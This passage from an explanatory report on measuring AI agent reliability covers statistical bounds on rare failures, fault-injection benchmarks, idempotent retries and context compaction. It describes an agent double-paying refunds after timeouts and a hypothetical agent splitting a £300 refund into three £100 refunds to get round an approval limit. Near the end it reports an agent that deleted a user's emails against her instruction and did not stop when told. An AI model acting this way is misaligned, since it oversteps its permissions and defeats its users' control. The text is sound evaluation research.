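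Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success in all of k attempts and add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. In their view, an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. Most pass^k tests would count that run as a failure unless handing over was the expected result. They also want testers to repeat the affected tests whenever the prompt, model or tools change. For example, a shop that rewords its refund instructions would need to measure pass^5 again.

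## How many runs does it take to measure a rare failure?

Running each task five times can show that an agent is erratic, but it gives almost no information about a failure, such as a double payment, that happens once in 10,000 refunds. A test of ordinary size would probably end without a double payment, and the shop would have to decide how much to trust the agent based on that result.

### The rule of three

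Suppose the agent pays twice in a share p of refunds, and the shop runs n test refunds that don't influence one another. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the shop can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

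p ≈ 3/n.

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent pays twice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 refunds therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a double payment. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, so the shop needs about 46,000 runs.

Allowing for even one failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that learned by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For the shop's target of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 30,000, 47,000 and 63,000. The shop also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps testing until the result looks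 good.

Safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can deploy agents, uses 375 cases from CliniCARE-Bench for its final check. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate for an agent that passes every case, and how many failures a day that bound would allow at a million tasks a day.

| Clean runs | Example | 95% upper bound | Failures per day still possible |
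|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | ToolEmu | 2.1% | 21,000 |
| 356 | OpenAgentSafety | 0.84% | 8,400 |
| 375 | *READY or Not* | 0.80% | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | – | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | – | 0.001% | 10 |

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks would have a 99.6% chance of passing all 375 cases, but at a million tasks a day it would fail about ten times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for chat models, whose test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Few benchmark reports mention the problem. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single rate without a confidence interval, so a reader sees a failure rate of 0% when the data are also consistent with 2%.

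The rule covers only the failures that the scorer detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for drug trials in which no harm was observed, but also recommends considering how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the shop's scorer catches only half of the double payments, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Repeating 100 test refunds 300 times each gives 30,000 runs but only 100 different refunds. If the agent pays twice only when a customer returns two items from one order, and none of the 100 refunds involves such a return, repeating them will not reveal the failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures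 can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### Errors over many steps

One run of an agent may contain dozens of steps, and small error rates add up. If each step goes wrong with the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this formula for programs that process a long series of inputs. Pass^k uses the same formula but counts attempts instead of steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a one-half chance (0.99^70) of completing 70 steps without an error. To complete all 70 without an error 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 7,000 steps.

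Counting steps instead of runs doesn't shorten the test. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 7,000 steps takes about 21,000 clean steps, which is 300 runs of 70 steps. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes the same 300 clean runs, by the rule of three.

The formula treats every error as final, although agents often notice their mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they matter, the chance of a good outcome after 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. But attempts at recovery can also cause harm, as in the double refund. A tester therefore has to measure recovery in the whole system and can't assume that it only improves the odds.

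Errors also cluster. Suppose the scaffold drops an important instruction in 5% of runs, the agent gets a fifth of its steps wrong in those runs, and it makes no errors in the rest. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 95% of runs are free of errors, instead of the 49% expected if errors were independent.

Clustered failures do more damage when one agent checks another's work. If each agent gets 1% of refunds wrong independently, both are wrong on 1 in 10,000. If they get the same refunds wrong, both are wrong on 1 in 100 and the check catches no errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates understates how often both fail.

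Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if their programmers worked separately.

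### Can testing prove very high reliability?

Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But testing cannot show that a system meets this target. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

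Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that when a system has run for some time without failing, an observer without prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By the same reasoning, 1,000 refunds without a failure justify little more than an even bet that the next 1,000 will also go without one.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without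 failures before they can trust the repair.

This arithmetic applies to agents and any other system judged only by its behaviour. Whether testing is feasible depends on the failure rate testers need to show. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing. They doubt that many such systems exist, since slow systems usually take longer per input and someone must check each answer.

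A refund agent is closer to the exception than a flight controller, because the shop can test many copies at once. The shop's main constraint is money. At the $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid, 30,000 runs would cost about $55,000. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would cost $5.5 million, and below one in a billion, $5.5 billion. The shop might pay $55,000, but nobody will pay $5.5 billion to test an agent whose mistakes could kill people.

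In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit. They write that cheaper computing allows much longer tests, but that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. If an agent is dangerous only when a payment service replies late, a test with a simulated service that always replies on time would not reveal the danger in 30 runs or 30 million. An agent's owner may also replace the model, and have to restart testing, before a long test has been useful enough to justify running it.

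Designers can also build a system that doesn't depend on one part being extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate safety mechanisms. In the shop, a payment service that recognises repeated requests would be such a mechanism.

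### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test is more informative if it measures how close each case came to failing. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimate the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% almost always looks safe when tested once.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities of particular answers from the model.
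2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score at that point, converted back, is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1%. −ln p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold step divides −ln p by 1.5 again, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

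Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share fell to 72% over a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes scores follow a bell curve.

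In another of their experiments, which had no attacker, they gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

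The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, and that the ten worst cases already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the mix, and their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test set. If customers start to send different requests, the line may be wrong from the start.

More basically, extending the line cannot account for system failures that the test environment never triggers. If no payment ever times out there, the data contain no information about the chance of a double refund after a timeout. The method is also expensive for agents. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost about $184,000 at the price above, more than three times as much as 30,000 ordinary runs. Stopping early on tasks that are clearly not among the worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest,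 would save part of that.

### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian methods let a team that has run a similar agent for a year use that experience when it tests a new one. An assessor first sets a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible failure rate. Each run without a failure then makes the lower rates more plausible. The danger is that the result may depend mostly on the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to claim that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but tests it for only a thousand. To make that claim, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

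Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only what the evidence supports and, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes, then takes the worst result among all the priors that fit it. Suppose the shop is 90% sure beforehand that its agent pays twice in at most 1 in 100,000 refunds, and it wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean runs, the shop's confidence is

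0.9 × 0.99999^n / (0.9 × 0.99999^n + 0.1 × 0.9999^n),

which reaches 95% after about 8,300 runs. If the shop starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 32,700 runs, slightly more than under the rule of three.

Such strong prior confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The shop would need eight earlier agents to reach 90%, all known to meet the rate of 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing would take about 300,000 runs without a failure for each agent.

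Researchers on self-driving cars use these methods to expand a fleet in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how limiting early deployment contains the risk while confidence grows with safe operation. It also describes methods that carry over evidence from an older version of the software. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption can be wrong for a new model, since even sibling models behaved differently in RetryBench.

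An assessor can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on the prior by trying several priors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems of several agents and reports the resulting range of average failure rates. A narrow range doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because it leaves out the uncertainty from running few tests.

### Splitting the risk

The shop knows which failure it is worried about, and this allows a much cheaper test. In the refund example, the second payment follows a timeout, so

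rate of double refunds = rate of timeouts × chance of a double refund after a timeout.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 calls times out after the money has gone out, and the agent pays twice after 5% of these timeouts. Double refunds then occur in 1 in 20,000 calls, so the shop needs about 60,000 ordinary calls to expect three of them. The confirmation would arrive on time in about 59,940 of those calls, so the tester would learn nothing from them about how the agent handles a timeout. If the tester forces the timeout every time, about 60 calls are enough to expect three double refunds. With one call per run, that costs about $110 instead of $110,000.

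Three double refunds is only the average, and about one test in twenty would produce none. If a test does produce three in 60 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. With 600 forced timeouts and 30 double refunds, the range narrows to roughly 3% to 7%, and the test still costs only about $1,100.

The shop can estimate the timeout rate from its payment logs, but that estimate is also uncertain. A hundred timeouts in 100,000 calls would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 per 1,000. A calculation that ignores this uncertainty looks more precise than it is. For example, *READY or Not* computes an exact 95% bound for the cases the system handles alone and combines it with an assumed success rate for the cases people review, without giving a confidence level for that rate.

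Yu and colleagues propose a similar calculation for harmful requests, multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, this gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 90,000 queries. But two of their four published results don't match the formula. Their inputs give about 1.5 per 1,000 for violence and extremism, not the published 11.5, and about 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, not the published 1.2.

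Splitting the risk works only if a forced timeout resembles a real one. The timeouts in the code that Rabanser and colleagues printed, for instance, could never lead to a double refund. Real timeouts also cluster on busy days, so the agent's second call may time out too, and the customer may receive three payments. A tester who forces only one timeout per refund would underestimate the harm.

If conditions change, the shop can often update one factor and keep the other. If timeouts rise to 1 in 100 during a sale and the agent responds to each as before, the shop can calculate the new rate of double refunds, 1 in 2,000, without running another test. If the shop changes the model, it has to repeat the forced calls but can keep its timeout rate.

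The product covers only the faults someone thought to include. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for the rest by estimating how often the assumptions about faults will be wrong and counting every such case as a failure. If 1 in 50,000 calls hits a fault the shop did not test, the total rises from 5 to 7 failures per 100,000 calls. But the 1 in 50,000 is a guess about unknown faults. Nobody at Anthropic would have listed the compiler bug that the company's own workaround was hiding, so the shop still needs to do some ordinary runs and keep watching its ledger after launch.

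## How can a benchmark test what an agent does when its tools fail?

Deliberately withholding a payment confirmation is an example of fault injection, in which a tester causes a fault under controlled conditions and observes how the system responds. By 1990, dependability researchers were already injecting hardware and software faults to check whether computers coped with them. Netflix later applied the idea to its live service with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's servers. Engineers call this practice chaos engineering.

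Shutting down servers tests only some of the failures an agent can face, because a tool can also return wrong data while every server is working normally. Iannillo and colleagues therefore inject faults at the point where the agent calls a tool and receives the result.

### The steps of a fault test

Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tool servers. A test with it runs as follows.

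1. The injector intercepts a tool call and reads the tool's name and arguments. To the agent it looks like an ordinary tool server, so nobody has to change the agent's code.
2. It chooses a fault from a weighted list. The options are a slightly altered value, a wrong value, data of the wrong type, an error message, a 30-second delay, and no reply at all.
3. It applies the fault for as long as the chosen persistence requires. A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes over several calls.
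4. It logs every fault that it causes.
5. The tester compares the run with a matched run that has the same task and random seed but no fault.

The matched run matters because agents also fail when every tool works. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task once without the injector and once with the injector on but passing everything through unchanged. The scores did not differ significantly, so the injector itself was probably not causing the failures. The log is also necessary because a planned fault may never occur. This happened in 55 of their 450 fault runs, in 29 of them because the agent never called a tool.

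Placing the injector outside the scaffold also exposes retries that the scaffold makes without a new call from the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the retry handlers in common agent frameworks. Google's framework has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, and LangChain also offers a retry component. If the shop's scaffold uses one of these, the second £40 could leave the account even though the model called the tool only once.

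To reproduce the double refund, an injector must let the payment go through and then withhold the reply. The code printed by Rabanser and colleagues never does this.

### How much do faults lower success?

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines fault injection with repeated runs and reworded instructions. The benchmark describes an agent's reliability as

R(k, ε, λ),

the average pass^k when the tester rewords the tasks at intensity ε and injects faults at intensity λ. The faults include timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits (a refusal because of too many requests), truncated replies, renamed data fields and outdated data. At the only fault level tested, λ = 0.2, the injector is set to interfere with 17.5% of calls.

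Gupta tested two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, for a total of 1,280 runs. Each model ran in two scaffolds: ReAct, a loop of reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% on the most heavily reworded ones. With both rewording and faults, it was 84.0%. GPT-4o did about as well but cost 82 times as much.

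The effect of faults alone is less clear because the published results conflict. In one experiment, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs with a mixture of faults, only slightly below the 96.9% without faults. But a chart in the same paper shows drops of 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion.

Gupta also concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that agents handle timeouts well. But each fault type had only 80 runs, so the success rates of 93.75% with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts correspond to five failures and one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. ReAct's higher recovery rate (38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion) could also be due to chance.

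Iannillo and colleagues found a much larger effect. They took 25 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of tool use, and ran them with two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. With three scaffolds, three conditions (no injector, injector without faults, injector with faults) and three random seeds, the total is

2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 25 = 1,350 runs.

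A language model scored each completed run five times, and the median became the run's score. Faults reduced the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. Most runs still finished, so the drop came mainly from worse answers. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

### Faults taken from bug reports

Gupta set the fault mix by hand. Iannillo and colleagues wanted theirs to reflect what goes wrong in practice, so they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and the threads where people report problems with them. Removing duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages left 57,240 threads, which GPT-4o sorted by type of failure and persistence for about $800. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The paper reports high agreement.

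About three-quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. Of the 13,824 usable threads, 71.2% concerned error messages, 19.1% wrong or malformed results, and 9.7% late or missing replies. Of the faults, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent, and 0.75% transient. The injector picks faults in these proportions.

These figures are shares of complaints, though, and nobody knows how many calls succeeded. Users are more likely to report a bug that occurs every time than a timeout that disappears when they try again. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. The bias matters for the shop because the double refund began with a single late reply, the kind of fault that bug reports tend to leave out.

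In the experiment itself, permanent faults dominated even more. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. One reason is the way the injector handles intermittent faults. The designers had wanted the share of faulty calls to match the share of intermittent reports, using the formula

a / (a + d),

where a is the chance per call that the fault switches on and d is the chance that it switches off. For delays, there were 51 intermittent reports and 157 permanent ones, so the target was 25% faulty calls. With d set to 0.3, a comes to about 0.1. But the finished program uses a as the chance that any one call fails while the fault is active, so only about 10% of those calls fail. The median run under faults made just two tool calls, so most intermittent faults never occurred.

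Permanent faults had the opposite problem. In most runs, the injector picked one at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent tried. If the fault was an error message, the agent had no working tools, and the best it could do was say that it could not do the task properly. In a Google Maps task, one agent said this and offered to try a different approach, and the judge gave it 0 on every measure. Another agent was supposed to convert units with a tool but did the arithmetic from memory without calling it, and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

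The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore mainly shows how much these tasks depend on tools. It is weaker evidence of how well agents handle faults, because the scores don't distinguish an honest report of failure from a useless answer.

### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues also compared the ratio of each model's score under faults to its normal score, where 1 means that faults did not lower the score. They found no sign that the larger model kept more of its score. The estimated difference between the two ratios was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the study could have missed a useful advantage for either model. The larger model completed 91.1% of its fault runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of this gap already existed without faults.

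A larger model also had little chance to do better in this test, because even a more capable model cannot repair a tool that fails on every call. The result covers only two models from one family on 25 tasks, so it is a reason to test large models under faults, but it does not show that size makes no difference.

The scaffold seemed to matter more. Faults lowered scores by 4.3 points in LangChain and by almost a point more in each of the other two scaffolds, which came from MCP-Bench and OpenAI. After a failure, the MCP-Bench scaffold usually switched to a different tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered. The MCP-Bench scaffold also made more calls, so it met 8.6 faults per run, compared with about two in the others. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of how well a scaffold handles faults from the effect of how many it meets, and Iannillo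 and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a better chance to recover. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that each chain together 5 to 15 tool calls. In 300 of these tasks, the agent can replace a broken tool with another tool or a series of tools. The tester decides in advance where the fault will occur and what the agent will receive, so the fault is the same for every model. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which gives 2,000 test cases.

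An explicit fault is an error message, while an implicit fault is a reply in the right format with impossible or contradictory content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can affect a single call or persist across calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the nine models completed with a standard prompt and with one that warned them tools might fail.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, once | Error, permanent | Bad data, once | Bad data, permanent |
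|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With the warning, Claude performed almost as well after a single error message as it did without one. Bad data was much harder for both models, because the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found something similar on 200 tasks, where a brief hint about the anomaly turned most failures into successes. Most of these agents could evidently recover once they knew what had gone wrong.

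Part of the improvement in ToolMaze may come from the scoring, however. In the 100 tasks without an alternative route, an agent facing a permanent fault succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem. The warning explains this, but the standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task, so some agents without the warning may have failed because they followed their instructions.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the six open-weight models in their study by size. With each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points and the rate of recovery from faults rose by 4.9 points, so recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from only six models, which were made by several developers and differ in training as well as size. Still, this is better evidence about size than the comparison of the two gpt-oss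 models, because agents in this test could usually find a way around the fault.

### Wrong results that look right

Agents might cope better with bad data if the software around them checked each result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's hardest tasks with implicit faults. A monitor added a note to the tool's reply, naming the property the result violated and the tools the agent could use to recover. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, this raised success across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%, so the agents still failed most of the tasks.

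In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) built checking and recovery into the scaffold. Their program looks for signs of failure, guesses the cause, chooses a matching response within a fixed limit on attempts, and then verifies the result. For example, it retries after a timeout but fetches fresh documents when the information is out of date. They compared it with four simpler strategies in 9,000 runs on 100 synthetic tasks with seven kinds of fault.

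The self-healing program completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 70.1% for a fixed sequence of steps without any recovery. Its advantage was greatest when the budget allowed only one recovery attempt (94.0% against 85.3% for retries). In a separate experiment where some tools returned plausible but wrong results, strategies without a verifier passed on a wrong answer in 13.2–17.6% of completed runs. Adding the verifier reduced this to zero.

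That zero needs a caveat, because the verifier only had to catch kinds of error that the experimenters had designed. The main experiment also ran its tasks through fixed software, without a language model. In a smaller test with a live model, the three strategies completed all 90 runs. With the verifier, 30 out of 30 runs succeeded, instead of 29.

Babu and Agrawal count wrong answers, which indicate harm more directly than a completion rate does, since a customer may act on a wrong answer. But their tools mostly look things up or calculate, so repeating a call does no damage. The 94.5% for simple retries is therefore no evidence that retries would be safe for an agent with a refund tool.

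ToolMaze has the same gap, even though 123 of its 270 simulated tools perform actions, such as booking a flight. Its one-off errors include a gateway timeout, which in real use may arrive after the booking has gone through. In the benchmark, the injected error replaces the call, so the booking never happens and a retry counts as a correct recovery. An agent that always retries would do well on these errors but could book two seats in real use. *Bench2Robust* (2026) uses controlled tool failures to train agents as well as to test them. If every failed call in such training is safe to repeat, an agent may learn to retry payments too.

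### When the action has already happened

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tests the case that the other studies leave out. The test system carries out an action and then loses or delays the reply. A separate record on the receiving side shows what really happened, whatever the agent's own software believes. In terms of the refund, the study distinguishes these outcomes:

- a duplicate effect, where the customer gets £80;
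- a lost effect, where the software reports a refund but no money went out;
- an orphaned effect, where the money went out but the agent's software has no record of completing the refund;
- an ambiguous outcome, where the software cannot tell whether the money went out.

Xu collected 96 responses from two language models on 24 made-up cases and replayed the resulting actions through seven versions of the software that executes them. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. The three simplest versions had no protection against repeated actions. The full version recorded each action before sending it and attached an idempotency key. After a fault, it checked whether the action had taken effect in the receiving system, a step called reconciliation.

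When the reply went missing or came late, each of the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 runs, while the full version never did. All 66 repeats involved alerts or tickets. In the other 34 runs, the action changed a status, and the receiving system rejected the second request because it allowed that change only from a particular earlier status. A payment service could protect the shop in the same way by rejecting a second refund for an order it has already marked as refunded.

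The paper's title comes from a version that kept the key but skipped reconciliation. This version made no duplicates, but in all 100 runs on the Linux machine it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full version resolved all 100. In the shop, a key alone would save the second £40, but the agent would still not know what to tell the customer.

With this protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so when Xu caused the evidence writes to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A shop might prefer that to a wrong entry in its ledger, but an employee would have to deal with each unresolved action.

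The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Xu recorded all the responses beforehand, so no model decided what to do after a fault. The 66% therefore reflects the test software and its schedule of repeated requests, not how often a live agent would retry. The lost-reply runs also reuse only 12 cases, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of runs on separate cases would. Duplicates are also not always harmful, since updating a ticket twice may have the same result as updating it once.

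Xu's first attempt also shows why a tester must log each fault. The original experiment included 500 runs with lost or delayed replies on each of two machines, but the software had not recorded which fault occurred in each run. Xu classified all these runs as unknown and ran a new experiment that recorded the faults.

### Quality scores and harm scores

Of these five fault studies, only Xu's counts harmful actions. The others mainly measure whether the agent completed its task or how good its answer was.

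| Study | Can an action succeed while its reply is lost or wrong? | What it scores | Does it count harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Only with an altered reply | Whether the final state meets the goal | No |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Only with an altered or delayed reply | Quality, as marked by a language model | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | No | Completion, recovery and unnecessary calls | No |
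| Babu and Agrawal | No, the tools mostly look things up | Completion and undetected wrong answers | Partly |
| Xu | Yes | Duplicate, lost, orphaned and ambiguous effects | Yes |

Gupta's benchmark comes close to measuring harm because it checks the final state of a database, but it checks only whether the agent completed the task, not whether it also did harm. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. The scorer checks for a confirmed booking in Bob's name on the right flight. An agent that also booked him on a more expensive flight would still pass, even though Bob would have two tickets.

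The five studies are not a complete survey. RetryBench also counts harmful actions. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports policy violations, one kind of broken constraint, alongside success on 6,800 tasks with repeatable faults. The fault robustness score of Rabanser and colleagues measures only how much accuracy an agent keeps when faults occur. Tests that inject faults are no longer rare, but a good result in most of them means only that the agent finished its work.

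A harm score alone would reward an agent that refuses every refund, so both scores have to come from the same runs.

### A refund test that measures both

For the shop, such a test could use a copy of the real scaffold, including its retry handlers, and a test payment service with its own ledger. A customer reports a broken £40 kettle, and the agent handles the case under three conditions:

1. Every tool works.
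2. The service pays £40, and the injector withholds the reply until the scaffold times out.
3. The injector drops the request before it reaches the service, and the scaffold times out in the same way.

The fault is transient in both conditions, so a second call would go through normally. The agent cannot use the timeout message to tell which condition it is in, so no fixed reaction is right in both. The table shows what would happen under four simple policies if the service doesn't recognise repeated requests.

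| After the timeout, the agent | Payment made, reply lost | Request lost, no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the refund tool again | £80 paid | £40 paid |
| Tells the customer the refund is done | £40 paid | Nothing paid, customer misled |
| Passes the case to an employee | £40 paid, case open | Nothing paid, case open |
| Checks the ledger, then acts | £40 paid | £40 paid |

A scorer that checks only whether the customer received at least £40 would give full marks to both the first policy and the last. The test therefore needs separate results for quality and harm. For quality, a program records whether the customer got the £40, how many calls the agent made and whether the case is still open. For harm, it subtracts the £40 owed from the total payments in the ledger. The harm results also include whether what the agent told the customer matches the ledger, which a human reader or a language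 model may need to judge if the wording is vague.

A fourth condition can test whether the agent breaks a constraint when a tool fails. The customer asks for a £300 refund, which needs an employee's approval, and the approval tool is permanently down. The right response is to wait or hand over the case. An agent might instead issue three refunds of £100, each within the £100 limit for refunds without approval. A benchmark that rewards workarounds could count this as a successful recovery, so the scorer should add up all refunds for the order and fail any run where the total exceeds £100 without approval.

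With 100 different orders, four conditions and five repeats, the test takes 2,000 runs, or about $3,700 at the price that Kapoor and colleagues paid per run. The £300 cases also need control runs with a working approval tool, which would add 500 runs and about $900. Without these, the shop could not tell whether the outage caused a breach or the agent would have ignored the rule anyway.

The shop should also vary how quickly payments appear in the ledger. With a delay like the one on Weibo, the last policy in the table could cost as much as the first. An idempotency key would prevent the overpayment, but the test would still have to check what the agent tells the customer while the ledger is out of date.

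## How can tests cover long sessions and groups of agents?

The £300 refund test checks whether an agent follows a rule that is still in its input. In a long session, the scaffold may have removed the rule hours earlier, and in a group of agents, the one that issues the refund may never have received it. Testing for these failures requires long histories or several agents, and a record of each model's input at each step.

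### How compaction loses a rule

When a long session has nearly filled the model's context window, most scaffolds do roughly the following.

1. After each turn, the scaffold counts the tokens in the conversation. It starts compaction at a set threshold, usually 90–95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise the progress so far.
3. It discards the old conversation and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
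4. At the next compaction, the model writes a new summary based on the previous one.

A summary written to help an agent continue its work will usually contain the goal, the finished steps and the next step, so it may omit a rule such as "confirm before acting" that the user gave in an early message. The agent then no longer has the rule, and later summaries can't restore it unless someone repeats it. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule has only a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries.

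The real case that Li and colleagues cite involved Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was using the open-source agent OpenClaw on her Mac mini in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the computer to end the program.

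Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds were deleted. The explanation that compaction removed the instruction comes from Yue. Li and colleagues describe the agent as resisting shutdown, but these reports show only that two messages had no effect. The model may not have received them in time.

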